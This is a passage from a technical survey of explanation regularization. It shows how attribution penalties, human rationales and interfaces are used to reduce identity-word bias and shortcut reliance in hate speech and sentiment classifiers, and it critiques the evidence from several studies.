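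$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the word gets a score of 1. The scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the outputs for $x$ and $x'$. For text, the baseline can be a set of zero vectors, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its vector.

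Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used these scores to train a convolutional classifier on 95,692 Wikipedia comments. Their penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in I} (a_i - k)^2$$

where $I$ contains the positions of the listed words, $a_i$ is a word's integrated-gradients score for the toxic class, and $k$ is the target. For identity words, they set the target to zero. The toxicity probability of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while that of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144.

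They compared the penalty with replacing every identity word by the same placeholder, which is close to deleting the words:

| Measure | No repair | Placeholder | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on all test comments | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.752 |
| F1 on comments with identity words | 0.692 | 0.528 | 0.697 |
| FPED on templates | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| FNED on templates | 3.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the differences between identity words and did not reduce F1. The placeholder got perfect zeros because it makes the template sentences identical for every group. These zeros also mean that all the identity words in the templates were on the list, so this test can't measure bias against unlisted groups. The improvement on real comments was much smaller. Among those with identity words, harmless comments wrongly flagged fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of the total.

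The penalty increased training time from 1 minute to 30, because Liu and Avci computed gradients at 50 points along each line. Using 10 points reduced this to 6 minutes. They could also repair an already trained classifier by training it with the penalty for two more passes through the data, although its F1 was slightly lower.

They also applied the loss to known toxic words, with a target of 1. This raised accuracy when the classifier was trained on only 1% or 5% of the training data. But with so little data, flagging every comment that contained a listed toxic word worked even better.

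### Sampling and occlusion

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues applied the same idea to BERT in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020). The simplest score they tried was occlusion, the change in the classifier's output when a mask replaces the word. Because this score depends heavily on the neighbouring words, pushing it to zero in a hateful post may stop the classifier from learning that a group name and an insult together are worse than either alone.

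Sampling and occlusion (SOC), from Jin and colleagues' *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), reduces this dependence. A language model replaces the words near the identity word $w$ with other plausible words, and the method averages the effect of masking $w$ over these versions of the text:

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\bigl[s(\hat{x}) - s(\hat{x} \setminus w)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is a version of the text with new words around $w$, $\hat{x} \setminus w$ is the same version with $w$ masked, and $s$ is the classifier's score for hate minus its score for non-hate, before conversion to probabilities. Kennedy and colleagues add $\alpha\,\phi(w)^2$ to the loss for every listed word in a post, where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\lambda$.

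Suppose that "Muslim" raises $s$ by 1 on its own and by another 1.5 next to an insult. Its occlusion score is then 2.5 in a hateful post and 1 in a harmless one. Bringing both scores to zero would remove both effects. If one in five of the sampled contexts contains an insult, the SOC score is 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.3. The classifier can bring this to zero by lowering the word's own effect to −0.3 and keeping the extra 1.5. "Muslim" then lowers $s$ slightly in most posts but still raises it by 1.2 next to an insult.

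The experiments used 24,353 training posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 7,896 training sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The researchers made the word list by picking out words that name groups from the most heavily weighted words in a bag-of-words classifier. This gave 25 words for Gab and 10 for Stormfront.

They measured false positives on New York Times articles that contained the listed words, 12,500 for Gab and 5,000 for Stormfront. They assumed that none of these articles was hate speech, apart from quotations. The false positive rate is therefore the share of articles that the classifier flagged. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent:

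| Classifier | Gab: F1 for hate | Gab: false positive rate | Stormfront: F1 for hate | Stormfront: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 22.2 | 55.4 | 7.7 |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4 | 10.2 | 54.6 | 7.5 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6 | 53.8 | 4.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8 | 55.6 | 6.1 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 9.9 | 55.0 | 4.6 |

On Gab, deleting the words and using the stronger SOC penalty each cut the false positive rate by more than half, but deletion lowered F1 by 4.5 points and the penalty by only 1.2. The classifier found 69% of the hateful posts with the penalty and 60% after deletion. SOC also had a higher F1 than plain occlusion at a similar false positive rate, as the invented example would suggest, but that difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

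The penalty also affected words that weren't on the list. "Mosques" and "Muhammad" fell hundreds of places in the ranking of words by average SOC score. Words such as "poisoned" and "infection" rose into the top 20, which makes sense because racists often compare people to diseases. But "stayed", "alive" and "ought" also rose into the top 20 and may be new shortcuts.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments with the original code and got less favourable results. On Gab, the weaker SOC penalty again improved F1, from 60.1 to 64.2, but the false positive rate fell only from 29.5% to 25.4%. Deleting the identity words lowered it to 15.7%. On Stormfront, the stronger penalty raised the false positive rate from 8.1% to 9.1%, whereas the original experiment had found a clear fall. They did not report results for the stronger penalty on Gab, which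 had worked best in the original. The evidence that SOC preserves hate detection is therefore better than the evidence that it reliably prevents false positives.

### When a group name is evidence

A target of zero is wrong when someone uses the group's name as an insult. After three steps in the worked example, the schoolyard taunt "you are gay" would get the same probability as "I am gay", 0.35, and the classifier would miss it. Liu and Avci acknowledge this limitation. SOC leaves more room for context, but only if the classifier can learn to tell the taunt from the harmless sentence by the surrounding words. Any other fixed target would have the same problem, since the right score depends on the post. People can give more specific guidance by marking the relevant passage in each post or writing rules about combinations of words.

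A word list can also omit groups. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested the effect of this on a classifier of misogynous tweets. They trained it with the SOC penalty and Kennedy and colleagues' list, then again with "woman" and "women" removed from the list. F1 for misogynous tweets fell from 60.5 to 43.7. BERT without any penalty scored 70.2, so even the penalty with the full list lowered F1 by 9.7 points here.

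### A penalty without a list

Attanasio and colleagues proposed entropy-based attention regularization (EAR), which treats all words alike. In each layer of a transformer, each token's new representation combines information from all the tokens in the text, and attention weights determine how much each one contributes. If nearly all the weight for "girl" falls on "girl" itself, its new representation hardly reflects the rest of the sentence. EAR penalizes such narrow attention.

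For each pair of tokens $i$ and $j$, it averages the attention weights over the parallel attention heads and applies a softmax to get $a_{ij}$. The entropy of token $i$ and the full loss are

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha\sum_\ell H^\ell$$

where $H^\ell$ is the average entropy of the tokens in layer $\ell$. Suppose a text has four tokens, and "girl" gives 97% of its attention to itself and 1% to each of the others. The softmax turns these values into 0.47 and three times 0.18, with an entropy of 1.28. Evenly spread attention would have the maximum entropy of 1.39. The minus sign in the loss rewards higher entropy, so training pushes the attention to spread out.

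Attanasio and colleagues measured bias on template sentences with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), on which random guessing scores 50%. They computed the AUC separately for each identity word and averaged the results.

| Classifier | English: F1 for hate | English: template AUC | Italian: F1 for hate | Italian: template AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.2 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 47.3 |
| SOC penalty | 60.5 | 78.1 | 81.7 | 45.5 |
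| SOC without "woman" and "women" | 43.7 | 68.6 | n/a | n/a |
| EAR | 70.8 | 80.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 |

On the English tweets, EAR matched SOC's reduction in bias without losing F1. For the Italian tweets, SOC used a machine-translated version of its list. The Italian results are much less convincing, because all three classifiers did slightly worse than chance on the templates. On a third dataset, EAR had an F1 of 91.9, but 88% of the test tweets were hateful, so calling every tweet hateful would have scored 93.6.

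EAR uses no human judgement, so it can't distinguish a shortcut from a good reason. In an ordinary BERT classifier trained on the English tweets, the words with the lowest entropy included "girls", but also "stupid" and "shut", which can be real evidence of abuse. Attanasio and colleagues suggest ranking words by entropy as a starting point for finding bias. A person could then review the list and decide which words should matter.

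### Correcting the classifier through an interface

People apply their judgement to a word list only once, when they write it. Mosca, Dementieva and colleagues (2023) built *IFAN*, a website where people can correct a classifier post by post. A user sees the prediction and the words with a LIME score above 0.1, then corrects the label or changes which words are highlighted. IFAN stores the highlighted phrases as new training examples. It trains only adapters, small layers inserted into the language model, so developers can restore the original classifier by switching them off.

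In a case study, three annotators corrected a small two-layer BERT model on 24 misclassified posts about Jews. One was a harmless question about how long Jews would be a majority in Israel, which the model had labeled toxic with 88% confidence. Their corrections produced 40 phrases, which the researchers repeated to make 120 training examples.

Training on these examples alone lowered the classifier's F1 from 0.79 to 0.31 when the feedback covered the errors it had made most confidently. When the researchers mixed in 500 of the original posts, F1 stayed at 0.79, and precision on posts about Jews rose from 0.95 to 0.97. This shows that the classifier can be trained on the feedback without much harm if original posts are included. It is weak evidence that the feedback reduced the bias, because the gain was small and the researchers did not test a classifier that received only the 500 original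 posts.

*XMD* (2022) combines a similar interface with explanation regularization. Users raise or lower a word's importance in one text or in all of them, and the system retrains the classifier with a penalty. This choice is useful for identity words because a user can reduce the influence of "gay" in a harmless post without setting the same target for every use of the word.

### Moderation by large language models

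Large language models that moderate comments also flag harmless ones. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several smaller open models, on comments that people had judged harmless. All the models made more errors when a comment contained offensive terms, and the larger models in each group usually made fewer errors. But about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive terms, and GPT-3.5 Turbo classified the comment "Yes you are" as toxic.

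To look for associations behind such errors, Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to imagine who would write a given comment and in what situation. They measured whether the imagined scenario was closer in meaning to various topics than the comment itself was. For comments the models had wrongly flagged, the scenarios shifted towards women more than towards men, towards political parties, and slightly away from racial groups. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest associations of the three, although it made fewer errors overall.

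An imagined scenario may be unrelated to why the model flagged the comment, and Wang and colleagues do not treat it as a faithful explanation. Their other experiment, in which putting a topic cue before a comment changed the false positive rate, is better evidence. It suggests that penalizing a few listed words would miss part of the problem. However, the study did not compare comments with and without identity words, so it does not measure identity-word bias directly. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may make fewer of these errors.

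Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves, are a harder case. The same word can be friendly from a member and abusive from an outsider, so no single target score for it would be right for both speakers. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that automated moderation fails to capture communities' varied attitudes to such language, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how large language models moderate it.

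A model's developer, or anyone fine-tuning an open model, can add an attribution penalty, though training then takes more computation. Customers of a closed commercial model can't. The main tests of SOC, EAR and IFAN used BERT, and Liu and Avci used a convolutional network. Mosca and colleagues also ran experiments with BLOOM, a large multilingual language model. Researchers are still working on attribution-based losses for hate speech classifiers. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) adds a loss term that aligns attribution scores with passages people have marked. It is unclear whether a similar penalty would weaken the broader topic associations that Wang and colleagues found in large models.

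## ER-Test: training with human rationales and testing on new datasets

A penalty on identity words lowers the attribution scores of only the words on a list. A human rationale, the set of words that a person marks as the reason for a label, gives the classifier a target for every word in the text, so it can also raise the scores of good evidence. If training with rationales teaches a classifier better reasons, the benefit should appear mainly on data from new sources, where shortcuts from the training data stop working. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared many versions of this training on such data.

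### From marked words to a training target

The marks on a text become a list with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for every other word. During training, an extra loss compares this list with the classifier's attribution scores. For these scores, Joshi and colleagues mainly used input-times-gradient:

$$a_t = \sum_k x_{tk}\,\frac{\partial F_y}{\partial x_{tk}}$$

Here $x_{tk}$ is the $k$-th number in the vector for word $t$, and $F_y$ is the model's score for the correct label before conversion to a probability. The method needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs one for each point along the line from the baseline.

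These raw scores can be tiny, so Joshi and colleagues multiplied them by 100 and applied the logistic function to get values between 0 and 1. Without the multiplication, nearly every word would end up close to 0.5. An invented review of four words, labelled positive, shows the result:

| Word | Human mark | Raw score | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −0.022 | 0.10 |
| wonderful | 1 | 0.004 | 0.60 |
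| Spielberg | 0 | 0.014 | 0.80 |
| film | 0 | −0.014 | 0.20 |

The classifier relies more on the director's name than on "wonderful". With $\hat r_t$ as the scaled score and $r_t$ as the human mark, three of the losses that measure this mismatch are

$$\text{squared error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (\hat r_t - r_t)^2, \qquad \text{absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t |\hat r_t - r_t|$$

$$\text{order loss} = \sum_{t:\,r_t=1}\left(\min\left(\frac{\hat r_t}{\max_{j:\,r_j=0}\hat r_j}-1,\;0\right)\right)^2$$

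The order loss compares each marked word with the highest-scoring unmarked word and is zero once the marked word scores at least as high. The next table gives the three losses for the example, and what they would be if the score of "Spielberg" fell to 0.50:

| Loss | "Spielberg" at 0.80 | "Spielberg" at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Absolute error | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| Order loss | 0.063 | 0 |

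At 0.50, the order loss is zero, although the name still counts for nearly as much as "wonderful". The other two losses reach zero only when "wonderful" scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Squared error pushes "Spielberg" at 0.80 down eight times as hard as "a" at 0.10, because the push is proportional to the distance from the target. Absolute error pushes both down equally hard.

Attention weights can serve as scores too. BERT-style classifiers usually base their prediction on a special token at the start of the text, which gives each word an attention weight in the last layer. Joshi and colleagues also tested a separate model trained to produce scores (UNIREX) and three more losses, for a total of 18 combinations of score and loss.

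### Film reviews, restaurants and products

Joshi and colleagues used BigBird-base, a relative of BERT that can read texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and trained it three times in each setting with different random seeds. For sentiment, the training data were about 6,900 short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Earlier researchers had used a heuristic to mark the reasons in these reviews, based on the dataset's sentiment annotations of individual phrases, rather than having people mark them.

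The trained classifiers then labelled product reviews from Amazon, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and Movies, a set of much longer film reviews. The table gives percent accuracy and its standard deviation over the three runs for some of the combinations:

| Scores and loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 |
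| Input-times-gradient, absolute error | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 |
| Input-times-gradient, squared error | 94.3 ± 0.1 | 90.6 ± 0.8 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 90.0 ± 5.6 |
| Input-times-gradient, order loss | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 89.5 ± 2.7 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 |
| Attention, order loss | 94.9 ± 0.4 | 91.5 ± 0.0 | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 95.5 ± 0.7 |
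| UNIREX, squared error | 93.8 ± 1.2 | 85.1 ± 7.2 | 82.3 ± 10.4 | 82.5 ± 8.2 |

Joshi and colleagues found that accuracy on SST hardly changed, with no significant gain for any combination. On the new datasets, absolute error did well with both input-times-gradient and attention. Other combinations did worse than no regularization.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that absolute error is strict enough to teach the model something without forcing every marked word to count equally. This is a guess, and not an entirely convincing one, because absolute error corrects small errors more strongly than squared error does. The choice of loss also mattered much less with attention scores, where even the order loss reached 95.5% on Movies.

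For natural language inference, the sentence-pair task, the models were trained on e-SNLI, in which people had highlighted the words that justified each label, and tested on a new dataset, MultiNLI. With input-times-gradient, five of the six losses raised macro F1 on MultiNLI from the baseline's 46.15 to between 52 and 56. However, *ER-TEST* also reports the same figures for the baseline and these five losses, including the standard deviations, as accuracy on a different test set, so one of the two columns is probably a copying error.

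### Edited reviews and template sentences

A new dataset differs from the old one in many ways at once, so ER-Test also includes two controlled tests. One uses contrast sets, which contain real texts that people have edited slightly so that the correct label changes. A classifier that relies on a film's director would give the original and edited reviews the same label. Consistency is the share of original texts for which the classifier labels both the original and all its edited versions correctly. On IMDb film reviews, consistency rose from 73.90% to 81.48% with input-times-gradient and absolute error.

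Functional tests use sentences built from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling typos, negation or a change of name. On average, every loss combined with input-times-gradient lowered the failure rate. The largest change was on sentences about flights in which negation turns a negative statement positive, where the unregularized model failed about 60% of the time and the model trained with absolute error about 40%. When the test swapped one person's name for another, the unregularized model failed less than 1% of the time. Names were therefore not much of a shortcut for this classifier, so these tests provide little evidence about how well a rationale removes a shortcut.

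### Three runs and an unstable baseline

The unregularized model's accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across three runs that differed only in their random seed, so one bad run could produce most of the apparently large gain on that dataset.

Joshi and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads, and named input-times-gradient with absolute error as an example of significant improvement on new datasets. The printed averages and standard deviations don't support this for the most striking gains. With three runs per model, they give one-sided p-values of about 0.12 for Yelp and 0.14 for Movies, above the 0.05 threshold. The same calculation gives about 0.05 for consistency on the edited reviews, so the evidence for that result is somewhat stronger. Picking the best of 18 combinations after seeing the results also makes it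 more likely that the best one did well by chance.

Another experiment in ER-Test shows how noisy the figures are. ER-Test varied the share of training reviews that had marks, again with input-times-gradient and absolute error. Accuracy on Movies was 92.4% with a random 5% of the reviews marked, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with half and 95.5% with all of them. Tripling the number of marked reviews is unlikely to lower accuracy by six points, so much of the difference probably comes from chance.

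Choosing the 5% by the unregularized model's own scores worked better than choosing at random. When Joshi and colleagues marked the reviews in which even the highest-scoring words had low attribution scores, accuracy on Movies was 96.5%, slightly higher than when they marked every review. This might save a developer a lot of work, but this result, too, is based on three runs.

### Word lists instead of marked passages

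Marking every review is slow, so Joshi and colleagues tried using a word list instead. They combined two published sentiment lexicons into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases, and treated every listed word or phrase in a review as marked. About 93% of the training reviews contained at least one.

| Input-times-gradient, absolute error | Yelp | Movies | Consistency on edited IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
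| No regularization | 92.07 | 89.83 | 73.90 |
| Marks for each review | 94.55 | 95.50 | 81.48 |
| Word list | 94.10 | 95.83 | 83.47 |

The word list did about as well as the annotators' marks, which is useful for anyone who can't pay annotators. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a general list of sentiment words transfers easily to reviews of restaurants and products, while marks made for film reviews partly reflect film vocabulary. The list did worse on the template sentences, where only one of the combinations that used it had a lower average failure rate than the unregularized model.

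A word list treats "funny" the same in praise of a comedy as in a complaint about a smell. If such a list works as well as marks for each review, the classifier may be learning little from the context of those marks.

Lists of words to ignore gave less encouraging results. Joshi and colleagues trained hate speech classifiers on posts from Stormfront with a target of 0 for identity words and 1 for all other words, then tested them on Gab posts. Without regularization, the false positive equality difference (FPED) was 1.09. Absolute error raised it to 1.43 and squared error to 1.50, but the order loss lowered it to 0.59 and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.8%.

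This is probably because absolute and squared error require "the" and "of" to be important evidence, which makes little sense, while the order loss requires only that they score higher than the identity word. The order loss was among the worst choices for sentiment, so a developer can't reuse a good setting on another task without testing it again.

### Is marking words worth the time?

Annotators can spend their time marking words in texts that already have labels or labelling new texts. To compare the two, Joshi and colleagues timed 178 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk on the same 200 reviews. On average, choosing a label took 141 seconds, marking the words that supported a given label took 110 seconds, and doing both took 263 seconds. The researchers then started from 1,000 labelled reviews and simulated different amounts of annotation time by adding as many labels or marks from the existing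 data as workers could have produced in that time.

Thirty minutes spent marking 16 reviews helped about as much on the new datasets as 24 hours spent labelling 615 additional reviews. With more time, labelling overtook marking. After 48 hours, consistency on the edited IMDb reviews had risen from 71.8% to 77.1% with extra labels and to 73.4% with extra marks.

The advantage of marking depends on workers taking 141 seconds to decide whether a short review is positive, which is surprisingly long. Participants in the EluciDebug experiment labelled 182 newsgroup posts in half an hour, or about ten seconds each. At that speed, 615 labels would take less than two hours. The Mechanical Turk times may include breaks, since workers there often do several things at once. The gain from 16 marked reviews also comes from three runs, which are too few to plan a budget around.

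### Collecting the marks through an interface

People can also mark words after seeing what the classifier relies on. In *XMD*, the interface that retrains a classifier from users' clicks, clicking "remove" on a word sets its target to 0, and clicking "add" sets it to 1. Words that nobody clicks get no target.

When users correct individual texts, they see only those the classifier labelled correctly. The attribution scores explain the predicted label, so strengthening a word in a misclassified text could reinforce the mistake.

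The designers of *XMD* trained BigBird-base on the SST reviews and reported these accuracies:

| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Squared error | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| Absolute error | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

The 12-point improvement on Movies is impressive, but the designers simulated the user clicks with the marks already available for SST. They also timed two graduate students, who needed about 60 seconds per text with the interface and 110 seconds when marking words without seeing the model's scores. This is useful evidence about speed, though from only two people, and it doesn't show whether people make worse decisions when they can see the classifier's highlighting.

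The results for hate speech were mixed. Squared error, with simulated removal of identity words from correctly classified posts, raised accuracy on the HatEval tweets from 88.2% to 90.1% but lowered it on Gab posts from 64.5% to 62.3%. Joshi and colleagues report nearly the reverse accuracies (63.7% on HatEval and 89.4% on Gab) for an unregularized model trained on the same forum, so one of the two has probably swapped the columns. Either way, accuracy rose on one dataset and fell on the other.

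### Do regularized models rely on the marked words?

The penalty acts on the scores from one attribution method, and these scores can change while the classifier's real reasons stay the same. The usual explanation for these gains, that the penalty makes the classifier rely on better evidence, may therefore be wrong. To check it, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained classifiers with one method and examined them with others. They again used BigBird-base, the SST reviews and absolute error, but trained each version 15 times.

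With more runs, the gains nearly disappeared. The table compares the results for gradient-based scores with absolute error. Ferreira and colleagues report macro F1 instead of accuracy, which makes little difference because these test sets are balanced.

| Study | Runs | Movies, before | Movies, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMD | not given | 82.0 | 94.0 | 89.0 | 94.4 |
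| Joshi and colleagues | 3 | 89.8 | 95.5 | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 15 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 94.4 | 94.7 |

Most of the disagreement is about the unregularized model's score, which varies by nine points on Movies across studies that fine-tuned the same language model on the same reviews. The lower this score is, the more regularization seems to help.

Attention scores did better in the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, raising the average from 91.0 to 93.1 on Movies and from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp. The standard deviation on Movies also fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that regularization helps partly by making bad runs rarer. This is useful because a developer usually can't tell a bad run from a good one by its score on the original data.

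The researchers used several attribution methods to find out what the models relied on. Attention in the top layer is a local method because it describes a single layer. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and input-times-gradient also takes the whole network into account. DecompX follows each word's contribution through all the components of the network, but it was too slow to use during training. In tests, DecompX was among the best methods at finding the words that determined a prediction.

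Plausibility here is the area under the ROC curve for ranking marked words above unmarked ones, so chance is 50%. Training with top-layer attention raised the plausibility of those attention scores from 35.6% to 78.6%. ALTI's plausibility rose modestly, from 59.0% to 64.5%. The other methods barely changed; DecompX, for example, went from 57.5% to 57.8%.

This is possible because the lower layers mix information between words, so the top-layer vector at the position of "wonderful" can contain information about "Spielberg". The classifier can then satisfy the penalty by putting all its attention on "wonderful" and still base its prediction on the name. Ferreira and colleagues call this hacking the loss. An interface that showed top-layer attention after such training would make the classifier look repaired when it still relied on the name.

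Training with input-times-gradient failed in a different way. The plausibility of the method's own scores rose only from 50.7% to 53.8%. The model could have reduced the penalty much further, but that would have raised the classification loss, so training reached a balance between the two losses that barely changed the scores.

### Forcing the classifier to use the marked words

These results leave open whether relying more on the marked words would help if a model really did so. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by turning the penalty into a requirement:

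$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{explanation}}(\theta) \le b$$

To choose $b$, they first trained models on the explanation loss alone and recorded how low it could go. For input-times-gradient, the lowest value on held-out reviews was 0.349. Ordinary regularization had stopped at 0.432, while the constrained models reached 0.358. The table shows plausibility on held-out SST reviews according to two methods, and macro F1 on the new datasets:

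| Training | Plausibility by the method used in training | Plausibility by DecompX | Movies | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | n/a | 57.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Attention, penalty | 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Rollout, penalty | 28.7 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| Input-times-gradient, penalty | 53.8 | 57.6 | 91.1 | 94.7 |
| Attention, constraint | 87.6 | 56.8 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout, constraint | 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
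| Input-times-gradient, constraint | 81.5 | 64.8 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

The models again easily satisfied the constraint on top-layer attention without any change that DecompX could detect. The constraints on rollout and input-times-gradient did make the models rely more on the marked words, but those models did worse on both new datasets and lost about 3 points on the SST test reviews. The versions that improved accuracy hardly changed which words the classifier relied on.

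Ferreira and colleagues also looked at individual runs, since averages might hide a link between plausibility and performance on new data. Runs with more plausible scores did not do better on Movies or Yelp, whether the researchers measured plausibility on the SST reviews or on the new datasets.

The constrained models are an extreme case, though. The target assigns no importance to unmarked words and, for input-times-gradient, equal importance to all marked words. A model forced to match it closely may lose useful context, such as a "not" that the heuristic failed to mark. The experiment shows that very heavy reliance on these marks is harmful, but a moderate increase might still help. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that the right amount is unknown, and they tested only one language model on one task.

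Still, anyone who claims that rationales improve a classifier by correcting which words it relies on now has to show that change with an attribution method not used in training. It would also help to train some models on randomly marked words. If those models also had fewer bad runs, the benefit would have little to do with the human judgement in the marks.

### When are marks informative?

If marks help only sometimes, a developer would like to know in advance which ones are worth using. A natural candidate is sufficiency, which measures whether the marked words alone are enough for the prediction. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, define it for a text $x$ with marked words $r$ as

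$$\text{suff}(x) = M(x)_j - M(r)_j$$

where $M(\cdot)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $j$. Suppose a classifier gives "a wonderful Spielberg film" a 0.80 probability of being positive, and "wonderful" alone 0.90. The value is −0.10, so the other words made the model less confident. A value of zero means that the marked words were exactly enough, and a high value means that the prediction also needed the rest of the text. Because a high value indicates low sufficiency, Kamp and colleagues prefer to call the measure contextual impact.

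They computed it for 14 classification tasks from six datasets, covering arguments, film reviews, hate speech, sentence pairs, grammar and named entities. They fine-tuned four small language models on each task, three times with a penalty on last-layer attention and three times without. They also trained models to pick out the marked words, because they expected informative marks to be easier to find.

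Sufficient marks were no easier for a model to identify, and they were not reliably more useful in training. The models often classified texts with high contextual impact correctly. For the regularized BERT model on arguments about new topics, accuracy differed by 62 points between the top and bottom tenths of texts by contextual impact. This relation is partly built into the formula, because a text can have a high value only if the model already gives its correct label a high probability. Cutting a sentence down to its marked words also breaks its grammar, and a model may react to that as well as to the missing evidence.

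The penalty itself had uneven effects:

| Model | Tasks with a higher average F1, out of 14 | Share of those gains that were consistent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 83% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 6 | 0% |

Kamp and colleagues computed a bootstrap interval for each gain by resampling the three runs, and called the gain consistent if the interval lay above zero. Only about ten of the 56 combinations of model and task had a consistent gain. The best evidence for marks came from BERT on the argument data. Its F1 rose by 14% when the test topics were new and by 1% when they were the same as in training, as one would expect if the marks discouraged the model from relying on topic words. But none of the other three models improved on new topics. Even BERT's gain doesn't establish that it used the marked words, because the penalty acted on last-layer attention,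 the score that Ferreira and colleagues found easiest to hack.

In HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, several annotators marked words in each hateful or offensive post. Training mostly worked better when the target included every word that any annotator had marked, rather than only the words they had all marked. Asking annotators to agree on a few key words may therefore discard useful information.

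### Hate speech studies in 2026

Researchers continue to train hate speech classifiers on marked words, but they still disagree about why this helps. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared four attribution methods on HateXplain and on posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They applied the penalty only to harmful posts, since a harmless post has no words that make it hateful. On HateXplain, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.84 with attention or LIME scores and stayed at 0.82 with input-times-gradient. On the Hinglish posts, it rose by 1 or 2 points.

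Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the penalty also makes explanations more plausible and more faithful, but they give no plausibility or faithfulness scores for the unregularized model, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Their test posts came from the same datasets as the training posts, so a gain on them is not evidence that the classifier uses fewer shortcuts.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) repeats the usual explanation that training on the words people marked as evidence encourages a model to attend to them, which improves generalization. It also raises a fairness concern, because a moderation system's explanations can be better for posts about some groups than for posts about others. Higher accuracy doesn't remove this difference, and reducing it required a separate training objective.

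Annotators also disagree about which words make a post hateful. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) retrains two attention-based methods with both the usual hard targets and soft targets, which can give a word a value between 0 and 1, and compares several losses. Soft targets seem a sensible response to the finding about annotators' combined marks. But the comparison uses a single random seed, so small differences between the losses could be due to chance.

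## Written explanations and rules as training signal

A human rationale shows which words in a text matter, but not how. In a written explanation, an annotator can also specify that a word's absence matters or that two words count only when they are close together, which highlighting can't express. A classifier can't train on the explanation directly, so a program first has to turn it into labels, target scores or new examples.

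### From a sentence to a labelling function

*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced BabbleLabble, a system in which an annotator labels a text and writes one sentence explaining the label. The system translates the sentence into a labelling function, a short piece of code that takes any text and returns 1 for true, −1 for false or 0 for no answer. It then runs these functions on thousands of unlabelled texts and trains a classifier on the labels they produce.

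One task was to decide whether a sentence from the news implies that two people are married. In an example from the dataset, Joan Ridsdale receives a large tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". Suppose an annotator labels Joan and Gordon as married and, with Gordon as person 2, writes, "True, because 'her husband' is right before person 2."

A semantic parser, a program that translates sentences into logical expressions, now has to work out what the annotator meant. BabbleLabble's parser applies 200 handwritten rule templates and needs no training. It can skip words it doesn't recognize, and it returns every reading it finds instead of choosing one. Four possible readings (invented here) show what happens next:

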